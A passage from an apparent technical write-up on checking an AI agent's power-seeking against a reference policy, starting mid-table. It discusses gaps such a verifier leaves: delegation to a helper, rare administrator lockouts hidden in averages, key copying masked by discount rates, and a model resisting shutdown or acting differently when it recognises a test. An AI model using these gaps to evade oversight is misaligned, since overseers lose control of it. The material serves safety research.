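| Bring about A2 | launches the helper | 0.50 | 0.75 | pass |

The requirement treats the same action differently in the first two rows, and no ceiling could do that. The third row is a serious failure if A1 is the ending in which the agent locks the administrators out. Measuring POWER for the lockout goal fixes this, because after the second step the agent scores 1 and the reference scores 0. The fourth row shows that delegation remains a loophole.

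An average can also hide rare behaviour. If the agent locks the administrators out in one run in 100, its expected POWER for the lockout goal exceeds the reference's by only 0.01, which is within the tolerance. A limit on the probability of reaching any high-POWER state would be stricter. An agent that does the same work more slowly fails a step-by-step comparison of the policies, because it holds its access longer.

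The discount rate γ also matters. When γ is close to 1, copying an administrator's key that was always within reach barely changes an agent's POWER, so an agent that copies the key along the way would have nearly the same POWER as one following a reference policy that leaves it alone. The difference could show up at γ = 0.5, but a rate that low would give little weight to options that take many steps to use.

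### What the verifier would still need to know

Somebody has to supply the reference policy. One based on records of human administrators doing the task might be too lenient, because administrators often have more access than any one job requires. A verifier with a complete model could instead compute the policy that finishes the task with the least POWER. But in the example that policy launches the helper, and an honest agent that disables the shutdown as instructed would exceed that policy's POWER by 0.25.

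The verifier also needs an upper bound on POWER in the states the agent visits and a lower bound on POWER for the reference. If each value could be off by 0.01, the comparison could be off by 0.02. In a small known model, the rest of the comparison is easy because the verifier can calculate how likely each state is at each step under each fixed policy, without searching for the best policy.

The agent's policy in untested situations is the hardest thing to obtain. In an environment without a "disable" action, the agent that would resist shutdown matches the reference perfectly. The requirement therefore has to hold across a family of environments, including some that offer more power than the task needs. For a language model, that family must cover different prompts, tools and memories, and test runs may not be enough if the model can tell a test from real use. A proof about the policy would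 avoid that problem, but it would apply only until the developer trained the model again.
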